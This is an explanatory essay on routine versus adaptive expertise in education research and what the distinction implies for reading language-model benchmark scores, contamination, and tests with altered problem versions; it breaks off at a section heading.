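# Routine and Adaptive Expertise as a Test of Whether AI Benchmark Success Reflects New Combinations of Methods or Familiar Templates

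## Routine expertise, adaptive expertise and familiar test items

Routine and adaptive expertise look alike until the problem changes. A routine expert applies known procedures quickly and accurately, and stays reliable as long as the type of problem and its constraints stay the same. An adaptive expert has the same skill but also understands why the procedures work, and so can modify them or invent new ones. The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki introduced the distinction in the early 1980s while writing about how children's thinking develops.

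Routine and adaptive experts can get the same mark on an ordinary test because most of its problems are familiar. To tell them apart, researchers use a matched-control design. They take people who perform equally well on routine problems and compare them on a task where understanding the procedures should make a difference.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar difficulty. Developers and outside researchers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A model may have been trained on the same questions or very similar ones, so a high score can come from either a new combination of methods or a familiar pattern, and the score alone doesn't show which. Education researchers have terms for this difference and a way to test for it, but they developed both by studying people, whose past practice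 is much easier to describe than a model's training data.

### Knowing how and knowing why

In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) start from the everyday skills that a society passes on to its younger members. Later researchers usually cite the version republished as a book chapter in 1986. Learners first pick up procedural knowledge, which consists of the steps of the skill and the rules for deciding when to take them. They get it from watching others, from instruction and from correction, and in a familiar setting they need nothing more. Conceptual knowledge is knowledge of the thing the skill acts on (the plant, in gardening) and of the world around it. It provides a reason for each step and grounds for choosing one version of a step over another.

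Nobody can observe conceptual knowledge directly, so Hatano and Inagaki name three signs that a person performs a skill with understanding. The person can explain why the skill works or, failing that, can judge whether variations on the usual version are appropriate or modify the skill when the constraints change. Only the explanation has to be in words, so a cook who cannot say why a sauce thickens but correctly rejects a bad shortcut understands the sauce in this sense. When the usual method stops working, someone without conceptual knowledge can only make small adjustments or use trial and error.

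Practice produces this knowledge only if the learner sees outcomes vary as actions vary and has a rough model, often an analogy from another domain, for identifying which variations matter. Hatano and Inagaki cite a five-year-old who had tried to grow a flower and compared the results with her friends'. She concluded that flowers are like people, who collapse if they eat nothing and fall ill if they eat too much. The analogy is poor botany, but it correctly predicts that overfeeding can harm a plant.

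Hatano and Inagaki use two growers to illustrate the difference between adaptive and routine expertise. An experienced farmer has watched crops respond to many seasons, and can probably cope with odd weather or a plant disease and advise less experienced neighbours. An amateur gardener raises Saint Paulias (African violets) by following a prescribed routine in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity automatically, without knowing what conditions the flowers need or what the fertilizer contains. The gardener's skill is useful only while the materials and devices stay the same. Both examples are meant as plausible illustrations, and Hatano and Inagaki did not test any growers.

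### The abacus experts

Advanced abacus users no longer need the instrument, because they picture the beads and move them in the mind. According to a slide in Schwartz's lecture *What can transfer teach us about effective instruction?*, masters could add and subtract fifteen numbers of up to nine digits, hearing a new one every two and a half seconds. Hatano and Inagaki report that such experts could repeat a series of fifteen digits forwards or backwards, while their memory span for letters or names of fruit was the usual seven or so. Hatano (1988) classified this skill as routine expertise in *Becoming an Expert in Mental Abacus Operation: A Case of Routine Expertise*. As Schwartz summarises the research, the masters kept getting more efficient at a stable task but did not build on that skill to learn other mathematics.

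Abacus masters add that string of fifteen numbers using a procedure that works on any sum of its type, including new ones, rather than by recalling a memorised answer. Learning the procedure to the highest level takes thousands of hours. Describing a model's performance as "routine" therefore does not imply that the model is reproducing memorised answers.

Routine skill also transfers further than the word "routine" suggests. In one study that Hatano and Inagaki describe, third-graders who took after-school abacus lessons became faster and more accurate at addition and subtraction on paper, and made fewer of the systematic errors that come from consistently applying a wrong method. But their understanding of the principles behind carrying and borrowing did not improve. The gain came from components that the two tasks share, such as single-digit number facts. A teacher who saw only the written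 sums could reasonably have thought that the children now understood them better.

Researchers disagree about how far the effects of abacus training spread to other abilities. Lo and Andrews (2022), in *The Effects of Mental Abacus Expertise on Working Memory*, compared 79 Japanese abacus experts, most of them children, with untrained Australian and Japanese undergraduates. The experts did better only on tasks that involved arithmetic. Wang (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Abacus Training on Cognitive Functions*, takes a more favourable view of the wider literature, concluding that the training may improve working memory as well as mathematics. Petrova (2026), in *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills*, reports a newer study that links the training to better mathematics scores, with attention and memory explaining part of the advantage. Whether abacus skill counts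 as routine expertise does not depend much on who is right, because a better memory is not the same as knowing why carrying works, and Hatano and Inagaki expected some spread in any case.

Of Hatano and Inagaki's examples, reading is the hardest to reconcile with treating novelty as a sign of understanding. Experienced readers of Japanese can quickly infer the meaning of an unfamiliar compound word by combining the typical meanings of its kanji, the characters that make it up. A study then in progress suggested that they could do the same with invented symbols once the experimenters had told them what each symbol meant. Although these readers combine known parts into something new, Hatano and Inagaki class the ability as a by-product of routine expertise, one that arises "not through understanding" but through well-practised patterns of processing.

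### Why some learners stop at routine

Hatano and Inagaki propose three factors that influence whether a learner develops routine or adaptive expertise. They call these proposals "speculations" based on scanty evidence.

One factor is variation in the task itself. Plants differ and weather changes from year to year, so traditional farmers have to keep adjusting their methods and keep seeing the results. A greenhouse removes that variation. A recipe also removes variation when it specifies one and a half cups of onion processed at a given setting, where an older recipe would have called for two medium onions, finely cut. Hatano and Inagaki suspected that modern technology, by making conditions uniform, gives people fewer chances to learn why their methods work.

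Another factor is pressure for reward. People who expect a reward for the right result avoid experiments, since the conventional version is the safest. The evidence is indirect, but it includes the researchers' own experiment, in which college students translated an English letter into Japanese. Students who expected an evaluation spent longer on the task and looked up more words in the dictionary, but they did less to spell out expressions that a reader could fully understand only by inference.

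The remaining factor is the surrounding culture. Members of a group that values understanding ask one another for explanations and tolerate some loss of efficiency while someone tries a new version, but in a group that values prompt performance, asking why seems a waste of time. In a later encyclopedia entry on expertise, Hatano, Ericsson and Hoffman give a revised list, which Hatano and Inagaki had published in 1992. It adds frequent discussion and debate with other people, and replaces variation in the task with regularly meeting problems that don't fit existing knowledge.

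### Expertise on two axes

The 1984 account seems to present routine and adaptive expertise as two diverging paths. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) instead places them on a graph with two axes. The horizontal axis is efficiency, the ability to retrieve the right knowledge quickly and apply it accurately. The vertical axis is innovation, the ability to move beyond what one already knows and generate new ideas or procedures. Routine experts are at the lower right, with high efficiency and low innovation, while adaptive experts are "presumably high on both". Schwartz's slides label the upper left, where innovation is high and efficiency is low, the "Annoying Novice".

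Treating efficiency and innovation as separate axes makes it clear that they need not conflict. Someone who can automatically solve parts of a new problem can give more attention to the rest. Efficiency can also hinder innovation, because a well-practised interpretation comes to mind first and may be wrong. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in which historians from other specialties, such as Asian history, interpreted decisions made by Abraham Lincoln. The historians distrusted the assumptions that came readily from their own time and looked things up, while college students given the same task relied confidently on those assumptions.

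Practice aimed at efficiency works largely by what Schwartz and colleagues call "problem elimination". The teacher gives learners something beforehand that is so close to the later problem that little is left to solve. This is a good way to train a surgeon for a common operation, but a test made of such problems measures only efficiency, the horizontal axis, on which routine and adaptive experts perform equally well. Schwartz and colleagues favour tests that include something new to learn from. They draw on double transfer experiments, which vary both how people are taught and whether the test includes such material.

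### Language models, benchmarks and contamination

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Training gradually adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text, using a sizeable share of the text people have put on the internet. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. The finished model can reproduce passages that occurred often in its training text and apply patterns shared by thousands of texts whose details differ, although it holds no searchable copy of that text.

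Benchmark questions also circulate on the internet, often with their answers. Contamination occurs when training data contains test items or equivalent material. Training on a semantic duplicate, which has the same meaning as a test item but quite different wording, may be enough for a model to solve that item. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) ranks leakage and contamination as the most important and most difficult problems in evaluating generative AI. One response is to keep test data secret. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

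The two fields use "sequestered" and "contamination" differently. NIST describes its test environment as "sequestered" because the data stay hidden from developers before the test. Schwartz and colleagues use the word for tests that cut the person off from books, colleagues and second attempts. They call help received during the test "contaminating" information, whereas contamination in machine learning happens earlier, in training.

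Keeping test questions secret addresses the problem of memorised answers but does not solve the education researchers' problem. According to a summary by the website Future Ethics, another NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that evaluators conflate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with "generalized accuracy", roughly the accuracy a model would have on the wider range of questions that the benchmark samples. The distinction is worth making, but a routine expert would also score well on the wider range if every question in it were of the familiar type.

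### One answer, three routes

How many pairs of different whole numbers from 1 to 20 have a product that is a multiple of 3? The answer is 99, and a model could reach it in at least three ways.

It could recall the item. If the question stood in the training text with its answer, the model can produce 99 without any counting.

A model could apply a template, a stored solution pattern that it uses because the problem resembles earlier ones. Hatano and colleagues describe human experts in a similar way, as sorting a problem into a known class and applying the routine for that class. Here, the routine for counting pairs with at least one multiple of 3 is to count all the pairs and subtract those with no multiple of 3. Twenty numbers make 190 pairs, and the fourteen that are not multiples of 3 make 91, which leaves 99.

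The model could instead combine two methods for the first time. Suppose it learned from coin-toss problems to count cases with "at least one" by subtracting the cases with none from the total, and learned separately from divisibility problems that a prime such as 3 divides a product only if it divides at least one of the factors. The two methods together solve the problem, but neither is enough alone. Joining them is composition, and it is novel if the model did not learn the combination as a unit.

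A model can write the same solution, line for line, whether it follows a familiar template or combines methods in a way that is new to it. Which of these it did depends on its training history, which the solution does not show.

Changing the question helps, up to a point. If 7 replaces 3, the recalled answer is wrong but the template still works, giving 190 minus 153, or 37. If 4 replaces 3, the template gives 190 minus 105, or 85, but the right answer is 95. The template fails because 4 is not prime, so two numbers that are not multiples of 4, such as 2 and 6, can have a product that is. The template misses ten such pairs. A solver who knows why the subtraction worked for 3 can notice this and adjust the method, which is Hatano and Inagaki's third sign, modifying a procedure when a constraint changes. But a model that answers 95 may have met the version with 4 in training, or have a second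 template for numbers that are not prime. An altered question therefore separates the routes only if something is known about what the model had already learned.

### New item, new method, understood method

Arguments about benchmark scores often treat three questions as one: whether the item is new to the model, whether the method is new to it, and whether the model understands the method. Almost any combination of answers is possible. An abacus master working on a new column of figures applies an old method to a new item. Someone reading an unfamiliar kanji compound has a new item and makes a new combination, but does so through a well-practised habit of combining, and Hatano and Inagaki see no understanding in this. A mathematician may remember that the answer is 99 and also be able to explain the trap in the version with 4. A contaminated item therefore can't be used as evidence of skill,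 but contamination doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

Newness of the item is the easiest kind of newness to check, at least in principle, because someone with access to the training data can search it. Whether a method is new depends on how finely one divides methods. The solution to the 99 problem is new if it is treated as a single method for that exact question, but not if it is divided into subtraction and counting, which are both familiar. Anyone who claims that a model combined methods in a new way therefore has to specify which components it had already learned and which combination of them it had not.

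A test of understanding can look for three signs: explaining a procedure, judging an unusual variation of it, and repairing it after a constraint has changed. Explanation is weaker evidence than the other two for a language model, because textbooks print the explanation next to the procedure and the model can learn it as text. The other two are harder to copy from existing text. In *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, an early attempt to apply the standards of expertise research to chatbots, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) proposed a case of this kind: chess in which the king may move two squares. They expected a human expert to adapt and a chatbot to struggle, because the altered game would not be in its training data. They did not run the test, and their description of chatbots as often failing at simple addition is out of date. The proposal also assumes that nobody had written about such a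 game, which would need checking for a model trained on much of the internet.

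## Education studies of learners with equal routine scores

If two people do equally well on familiar problems but one does much better on an unfamiliar one, the difference should come from something other than routine skill. The matched-control design depends on this inference, which holds only if the two people had equal routine skill at the start. If the familiar problems were too easy, or the test recorded accuracy but not speed, the person who did better may already have had more routine skill.

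Education researchers use the design in two ways. Some compare people who already work differently. This is close to what Hatano and Inagaki had in mind, because expertise takes years to form, but people with different working habits often also differ in schooling, family and general ability. Others create the difference by teaching two groups in different ways. This rules out many rival explanations, but the studies cover only a few hours or weeks of learning, which is too short for anyone to become an expert.

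### Danish pupils who get the sums right

Jóelsdóttir, Sunde and colleagues (2024), in *Routine and Adaptive Experts*, tested 2,216 Danish pupils in Grades 3, 6 and 8, whose median ages were 9, 12 and 14. The pupils added and subtracted large numbers, and the two older grades also multiplied. Every task was designed to allow a shortcut. For example, a pupil can add 199 and 323 column by column, or add 200 and 323 and take one away. To subtract 686 from 703, a pupil can count up 14 from 686 to 700, then 3 more to 703, which gives 17.

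The written test took an hour and had three phases. Pupils first solved each task however they liked, which showed what they do by habit. Then they solved the same tasks again in as many different ways as they could, which gave them a chance to show methods they knew but hadn't chosen. Finally, they marked the best of their own solutions to each task. This last phase is close to one of Hatano and Inagaki's signs of understanding, the ability to judge variations on a procedure.

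Jóelsdóttir and colleagues classed pupils as experts if they made at most one error on 8, 9 or 12 tasks, depending on their grade. Of the 818 experts, 425 never used a shortcut in the first phase and counted as routine experts. Another 188 used a shortcut on at least three tasks (four in Grade 8) and counted as adaptive experts. The remaining 205 fell in between. The researchers had planned a stricter definition of adaptive expertise but loosened it because so few pupils used shortcuts.

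In the mathematics part of Denmark's compulsory national tests, which covers algebra, geometry and statistics as well as arithmetic, the adaptive experts scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than the routine experts. A gap of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 69th. In reading, which Danish schools test in Grades 6 and 8 but not in Grade 3, the gap was only 0.19 standard deviations.

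The adaptive experts' advantage was larger in mathematics than in reading, which the researchers used as a stand-in for general achievement. If these pupils were just better all round, the two gaps should be about the same size. Jóelsdóttir and colleagues infer that the type of expertise matters more here than general intelligence. That goes further than the data allow, since pupils who are good at abstract reasoning but not especially good readers would also show a larger gap in mathematics. The researchers are more careful about cause and effect, noting that a survey taken at one moment can't show whether adaptive habits raise achievement or high achievers pick up adaptive habits.

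The shared accuracy threshold also matches pupils only loosely. Two pupils with full marks on a test of eight sums may differ a lot in the hardest sum they could manage. The researchers also did not measure speed, which is part of routine expertise. Some of the 0.49 gap may therefore reflect ordinary arithmetical skill that a short test couldn't detect. A closer match would pair pupils in the same grade with equal scores and times on a longer, harder test.

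Sex also complicates the comparison. Boys and girls were about equally likely to be experts, but three-quarters of the adaptive experts were boys, while 59% of the routine experts were girls. If adaptive habits raised mathematics scores, the boys among the experts should have scored somewhat higher than the girls. Jóelsdóttir and colleagues report no such difference, but this is weak evidence because the expected gap is small. Leaving out the pupils between the two groups, about 45% of the boys and 16% of the girls were adaptive. Multiplying that difference of 29 percentage points by the 0.49 standard deviation gap between adaptive and routine experts gives only 0.14 standard deviations.

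The second and third phases also make it less clear what "routine" means for these pupils. When the researchers asked for more methods, the routine experts came up with a shortcut on 15% of the tasks, so some of them knew one. But they chose it as the best method only a fifth of the time, compared with 72% for adaptive experts. A child whose teacher prefers the standard written method may avoid shortcuts for that reason alone. The proportion of adaptive experts stopped growing after Grade 6, which Jóelsdóttir and colleagues attribute to schools' emphasis on standard methods. If they are right, the classification partly reflects which methods are rewarded in the classroom.

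### Experience and theory in adults

Schliemann and Acioly (1989) studied experienced Brazilian bookmakers with different amounts of schooling who took bets on the *jogo do bicho*, a popular lottery that uses animals in place of numbers. As Schwartz and colleagues summarise the results, the bookmakers all handled routine bets with similar procedures, but those with more schooling were more flexible and could work out methods for unfamiliar problems. The bookmakers were well matched in one respect, since they all did the same job in much the same way. But nobody assigned their schooling, and those who stayed at school longer may have been quicker learners to begin with.

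Barnett and Koslowski (2002), in *Adaptive expertise*, compared how restaurant managers, business consultants with no restaurant experience, and undergraduates from outside business studies handled new problems about running a restaurant. The consultants did best and used more theoretical reasoning, which Barnett and Koslowski attributed to differences in work experience. In *Deep Processing and Expertise* (1997), they had already proposed that people who learn to reason about causes in one field can do the same in another, perhaps if they have some basic knowledge of the new field.

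The managers and consultants weren't matched on routine skill, since the managers presumably knew far more about the daily running of a restaurant. In a way that makes the result more striking, because the consultants gave better answers with less routine skill in the business. However, consultants regularly advise unfamiliar companies, so they were used to this type of task even though the restaurant was new to them. The managers may have been the only professionals in the study who faced something outside their routine.

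### Burgess's eagle task

All these studies ask people to solve a new problem with what they already know. Schwartz and colleagues argue that such tests can make people look less capable than they are, and illustrate this with an experiment by Kay Burgess. Burgess asked fifth-graders and college students, none of whom had studied the subject, to write a plan for increasing the number of bald eagles in their state. The college students wrote better sentences, but both groups' plans were so far from an expert's that they counted as almost entirely wrong.

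Burgess then asked the same people what they would like to know to make a better plan. The fifth-graders wanted to know what eagles eat, how big they are and which trees they live in. The college students asked what kinds of ecosystem support eagles, what had caused the decline and whether other animals would have to recover first. The college students' questions are much better starting points for research, a difference that did not appear in the test of unaided problem solving.

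Schwartz and colleagues say the questions measure preparation for future learning, meaning how well earlier learning helps a person learn from new material rather than answer unaided. Burgess had no time to let the participants go on to learn about eagles, so the idea that better questions would have led to better plans is an inference. The match between the groups is also weak because both scored close to zero, and equal scores at the bottom of a scale can hide a large difference, just as equal full marks can.

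Workshop leaders later gave the eagle task to several groups of school principals. Apart from one former biology teacher, the principals could not produce a workable plan either. Some proposed moving adult eagles in from other areas or raising chicks in captivity, treating eagles like wolves or bears. These proposals overlooked imprinting, in which eagles form lasting attachments to a territory or to the people who raise them. But the principals had little confidence in these ideas. When the leaders asked how they would learn more, they named people to consult and thought about how to win local support. They also began searching online without being told to, and were making progress when the workshop ended.

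Testing people on a single attempt at a problem can even make helpful experience look harmful. Schwartz and colleagues mention studies of people who switch to new software, such as a different word processor. Old habits often slow them down at first, and the benefit of their experience shows only after some practice.

A 1998 experiment, which Schwartz and colleagues also describe, went further than Burgess by letting people learn. Some college students graphed simplified data from classic memory experiments and looked for patterns, while others read and summarised a chapter about the same experiments. The students who had drawn graphs did worse on a true-or-false question about the findings. A few days later, both groups heard the same lecture and were then asked to predict the results of a new experiment. The students who had drawn graphs did much better. Sears and Schwartz write in *Instrumentation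 In Learning Research* that the graphing had prepared them to learn more from the lecture.

### Schwartz and Martin's worked example

Schwartz and Martin's experiment in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning* (2004) is the clearest example of a double transfer design. They included the learning material in the test for only half of the pupils.

The topic was standardised scores, which let people compare results from different scales. For example, a mark of 80 in a class with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 is two standard deviations above average. A mark of 85 in a class with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10 is only one standard deviation above average, so the 80 is the more unusual result even though it is the lower mark.

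In Experiment 1, Schwartz and Martin assigned six high-school classes to one of two kinds of lesson. In the invention classes, pupils received data and had to invent their own way of comparing scores from different distributions. The researchers hoped the attempt would help pupils notice what a good method must take into account, but did not expect them to find the correct one. Pupils in the practice classes received the same data but were taught a graphical method for standardising scores, which they then practised.

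All the pupils later took a test with a hard problem on standardised scores near the end. Within each class, half of the test papers also contained a worked example, which showed the procedure that the hard problem required. These are the percentages of pupils who gave an acceptable answer to the hard problem:

| Lesson | No worked example in the test | Worked example in the test | Change in percentage points |
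|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 30.4% | 60.8% | +30.4 |
| Practice | 32.0% | 29.2% | −2.8 |

In the invention group, pupils who had the worked example scored 60.8 − 30.4 = 30.4 points higher than those who did not. In the practice group, pupils who had the example scored slightly lower than those who did not, a difference of 29.2 − 32.0 = −2.8 points. The gap between these two differences, 30.4 − (−2.8) = 33.2 points, estimates how much more the invention group learned from the example than the practice group did.

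An ordinary test has no worked example, so it would have shown only that the invention group scored 30.4% and the practice group 32.0%. A teacher would have concluded from these scores that the two lessons were equally good, or that practice was very slightly better. If every pupil had received the example, the invention group would have scored 31.6 points higher, but the reason would have been unclear. That group might have learned more from the example, or might already have known how to solve the problem. The second explanation is unlikely because the invention group did no better than the practice group when neither had the example.

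The example came with a problem on the same page, and Schwartz's *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer* reports that more than 85% of pupils in both groups solved it. Pupils in the practice group therefore had not simply skipped the example, and they could carry out the procedure when it was in front of them. Most of them then failed to use it on the hard problem, which did not tell them that the same procedure applied.

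### What six classes can establish

The experiment had only 23 to 25 pupils in each of its four cells, so one pupil changes a cell's percentage by about four points. The percentages correspond to 7 and 14 out of 23 pupils in the invention group, and to 8 out of 25 and 7 out of 24 in the practice group. If the pupils are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 33.2-point estimate runs from about −4 to 71 points, so the true effect could be very large or zero. The simpler comparison between the two groups that had the worked example is somewhat more certain, with a difference of 31.6 points and an interval from about 5 to 59.

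Even those intervals are probably too narrow, because Schwartz and Martin assigned whole classes to a type of lesson. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and classmates, so six classes give less information than 95 separately assigned pupils would. Splitting each class between the two versions of the test helps, because a class that was better at statistics should have done better both with and without the example. But the invention classes may still have happened to contain more pupils who were good at learning from examples.

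The result also depends on a single target problem. On another item in the experiment, 28% of the pupils misapplied the mean deviation, the average distance of the scores from their mean, which is a reason for caution about how far the benefit spreads. One would expect a routine expert to make this kind of error, using a known procedure where it does not fit. Pupils who had the worked example did not need to invent anything to solve the target problem. They had to recognise that the procedure they had just seen would work again. Solving it is evidence of preparation for future learning, which is only one part of adaptive expertise.

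Schwartz and Martin obtained similar results in Experiment 2, in which classroom teachers gave the lessons. This makes it less likely that the method works only when a researcher teaches it.

### Replications and contrary results

Sears and Schwartz tested the idea by teaching 76 university students who knew little or no statistics about the chi-square formula, which measures how far observed counts depart from expected ones. All the students received the same material, but one group tried to invent a formula before reading the lesson, while the other read the lesson first and then applied it to the same problems. Students worked alone or in pairs, and all took the final test alone.

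Students who invented first did no better on calculations with the formula or on questions about how it works. The final test also had a two-part question about a new topic, the agreement between two people rating the same things. The first part introduced the topic, and the second required students to adapt the chi-square formula to it. Here the students who had invented first did better, especially those who had worked in pairs. The two orders took about the same time, so extra study time does not explain the result. But every student received the introduction to the new topic, so the experiment lacks the comparison Schwartz and Martin used to separate learning during the test from what pupils already knew.

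The study comes from a larger project with mixed results. Sears's *Effects of Innovation Versus Efficiency Tasks on Collaboration and Learning* describes an earlier experiment that found few significant differences in learning between the two kinds of task, although students shared more knowledge when they had to invent.

In a study of eighth-graders that Schwartz describes, the groups were the most closely matched on routine performance. The pupils studied density and speed, which are both ratios. One group learned the formula for density and applied it to pictures of buses full of clowns. The other group had to invent a number for how crowded each bus was. When the pupils redrew the pictures from memory the next day, both groups remembered similar amounts of surface detail, but the group taught the formula reproduced the ratio of clowns to space less often.

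A few days later the pupils had to describe the pressure that springs exert on plates of different sizes, a new topic for them. The formula group used a ratio only 41% as often as the invention group. The researchers then taught the formulas to the invention group as well, and both groups practised on word problems and scored equally well on a test of them. But when the pupils had to describe the stiffness of trampolines two weeks after the practice, the formula group still used a ratio only 36% as often as the invention group. *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments of this kind, the first with 128 pupils.

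Schwartz's draft cautions that some of the invention group's advantage may itself come from a practised routine. The springs and the trampolines required pupils to find a compact way to describe a set of data. The physics was new to both groups, but only the invention group had practised this kind of task in its lessons. According to the draft, the study was designed to show the harm of giving formulas too early, not to support strong claims about the benefits of inventing.

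Etkina, Gentile and colleagues, in *Searching for “Preparation for Future Learning” in Physics*, attempted a replication with 57 university students in 2009. They matched the groups more carefully than most studies do. They divided the students into high, middle and low scorers on their exams, formed lab teams with one student from each level, and randomly assigned the teams to three conditions. Some teams had to invent a quantity that describes how well a material conducts heat. Others measured the same property using step-by-step instructions. The control teams did an unrelated experiment with bowling balls. The next day, all the students read the same text about conductivity and answered questions on it.

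The inventors had the highest average total, 3.98, against 3.45 for the teams with instructions and 3.20 for the control teams. Only the difference between the inventors and the control teams was statistically significant. The most important comparison is between inventing and following instructions on the same topic. Its p-value was 0.19, so a gap at least this large would not be unusual if the two labs were equally effective. Etkina and colleagues call this difference "marginal", which overstates the evidence. But the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, and a study of this size could easily fail to confirm a real effect that large.

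The inventors also spent more time on the second day, an average of 162 minutes compared with 127 for the teams with instructions. Etkina and colleagues suggest that the struggle in the lab made the students more interested in the text. They accept that their data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that students who spend longer on a text learn more from it, and they rely on earlier research to dismiss it. All the students received the text, so this experiment, too, has no comparison group without it.

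By contrast, TIE, a publication for international schools, describes research in which studying worked solutions generally prepared students better than inventing did. The researchers suggest that inventing may motivate students and show them what they don't know, while a worked solution gives them basic knowledge in a more usable form. *Learning from direct instruction* (2017) describes the results on inventing as contradictory and suggests that students may need practice at inventing before it helps them. In *Investigating the Mechanisms of Learning from a Constrained Preparation for Future Learning*, Siler, Klahr and Price found that the effect of a preparatory activity depended on what students already knew, though in their second study this was true only of the more able students.

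These disagreements are mostly about teaching, and they weaken the case for invention more than the case for the test design. A test that includes something to learn is still a good way to find out whether worked solutions prepare some students better. The evidence that students with equal scores on routine questions can differ in their ability to learn is reasonably strong, because it comes from several experiments with different topics and age groups. The evidence that inventing produces better learners is much weaker.

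### New to the teacher or new to the student

A matched comparison also needs a task that is new to the people who take it, and the test writer may be a poor judge of that. In *Can We Assess Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer?*, Rebello (2009) raised this objection to the two axes of efficiency and innovation that Schwartz and colleagues had proposed. Rebello agreed that schools should aim for both, but thought the claim that most tests measure only efficiency was made from the expert's point of view.

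In a simple physics textbook problem, finding a block's acceleration from its mass and a single force takes one equation and no ingenuity. A slightly harder problem leaves out the acceleration, so the student has to work it out from the block's motion and then use it in a second equation. This is routine for a lecturer but new to a student who has never had to combine two equations, and in this sense the problem tests that student's innovation as well as efficiency.

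Rebello proposed rating every problem on both scales, from 0 to 5. Teachers would answer questions such as how far the student can follow a recipe, how similar the task is to one the student has done before, and how much it requires ideas from different sources. Researchers would also watch students work and record how much help they needed, since teachers may misjudge what their students find new. Rebello presented no data, and in a talk the following year Rebello and Gire described the rating scheme as still to be developed.

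Schwartz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but the double transfer design partly addresses the objection. The researchers decide what both groups learn in the lessons and supply the new material, so they don't have to guess how much practice each pupil has had with it. But pupils also learn things outside the lessons. About three in ten of Schwartz and Martin's pupils solved the hard problem without the worked example, so the material may not have been very new to some of them.

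The objection applies more strongly to studies that sort existing experts. The Danish curriculum emphasises methods that use the properties of numbers over standard written procedures. A pupil drilled in rounding 199 up to 200 will use that shortcut on the test, and will count as an adaptive expert after using a few other drilled shortcuts. To tell which pupils adapted a method and which repeated one, the researchers would need to know what each class had practised. Such records are even harder to get for language models.

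Rebello points out that a problem that once required innovation may stop requiring it as students learn, which makes the ratings hard to use in tests given before and after a course. A two-equation problem may be a fair test of a student's innovation in September but a test of the same student's efficiency by the spring.

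## Benchmark items compared with altered versions

Schwartz and Martin gave the same hard problem to pupils who had learned in different ways. Most matched tests of language models instead keep the model the same and change the problem. The model answers a benchmark item and then an altered item, a version of the same problem with different wording, different numbers or a different required method. Each model serves as its own control, so researchers don't have to find two models with equal routine skill.

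But the original and altered items have to be equally difficult, just as the groups of pupils had to be equally skilled. If the altered version is harder for everybody, a model can do worse on it without having relied on a template.

### One problem, three alterations

MATH is a benchmark of problems from American high-school competitions. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random, and the solver has to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick the three. Ten of these are runs of neighbours, since each person is in the middle of exactly one run, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

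| Version | Problem | Correct answer | Answer by the original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Ten lamps stand in a ring and three fail at random. What is the chance that the dark lamps form one unbroken run? | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| New numbers | The table has twelve people instead of ten. | 3/55 | 3/55 |
| Old method fails | The three of the ten speak in a random order. What is the chance that the first sits next to the second, and the second next to the third? | 1/36 | 1/12 |

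A model that recognised only the original sentences might fail on the lamps, and one that had memorised only the answer would give 1/12 for twelve people. A model that had learned the counting routine would get both right but fail on the last version, where the second speaker has to be the person in the middle. That happens in one in three speaking orders, so the old answer has to be multiplied by 1/3. Hatano and Inagaki count making this correction as one of the signs of understanding.

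The first two alterations are illustrations, but the last comes from Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *MATH-Perturb*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on it 20 times. The model answered correctly ten times. In three of its ten errors, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

### New wording and new numbers

Strong recent models do about as well on reworded problems as on the originals. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 short programs, each of which generates engineering exam problems with new numbers. Its latest version, from October 2026, tests eleven models on paraphrases of 275 of these problems. For nine models, the results rule out a change in score of more than five percentage points in either direction, and no model's change was statistically significant. The models were evidently not relying on the exact wording, but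 they may still have been relying on familiar methods, because the problems come from standard textbooks. A model that has learned the textbook way to calculate the volume of a chemical reactor can use it however the question is phrased.

EngTrace also tests new numbers, with 15 problems from each program. GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.9% on average but solved all 15 problems for only 72% of the programs. Random slips alone could account for this result, even if the model's methods still work when the numbers change. A model that slipped at random on 3.1% of problems would get all 15 right only about 62% of the time. The engineers who read the wrong answers traced most of them to calculation errors.

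Rewording a question can also make it harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Each question appears in its original form, as a paraphrase, and in a version that describes the people or things in it indirectly instead of naming them. A model that does worse on the indirect version may have memorised the familiar wording, or it may have failed to work out who or what was meant, so the paraphrase gives a clearer comparison with the original.

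Older models were much more sensitive to such changes. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in grade-school word problems. They found that adding one clause that looked relevant but was not cut accuracy by up to 65%. That year, Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues changed the numbers in MATH problems and reported that scores fell by 58% to 80% of their original values. Huang and colleagues found no gaps of that size in the newer models they tested a year later, and attributed the change to progress.

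Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models, the strongest from 2025. The stronger models mostly withstood paraphrases, spelling mistakes and odd formatting. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

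Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *EngiBench* that even strong models were less accurate on altered engineering problems. But the altered versions change the context and the numbers together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

### MATH-Perturb

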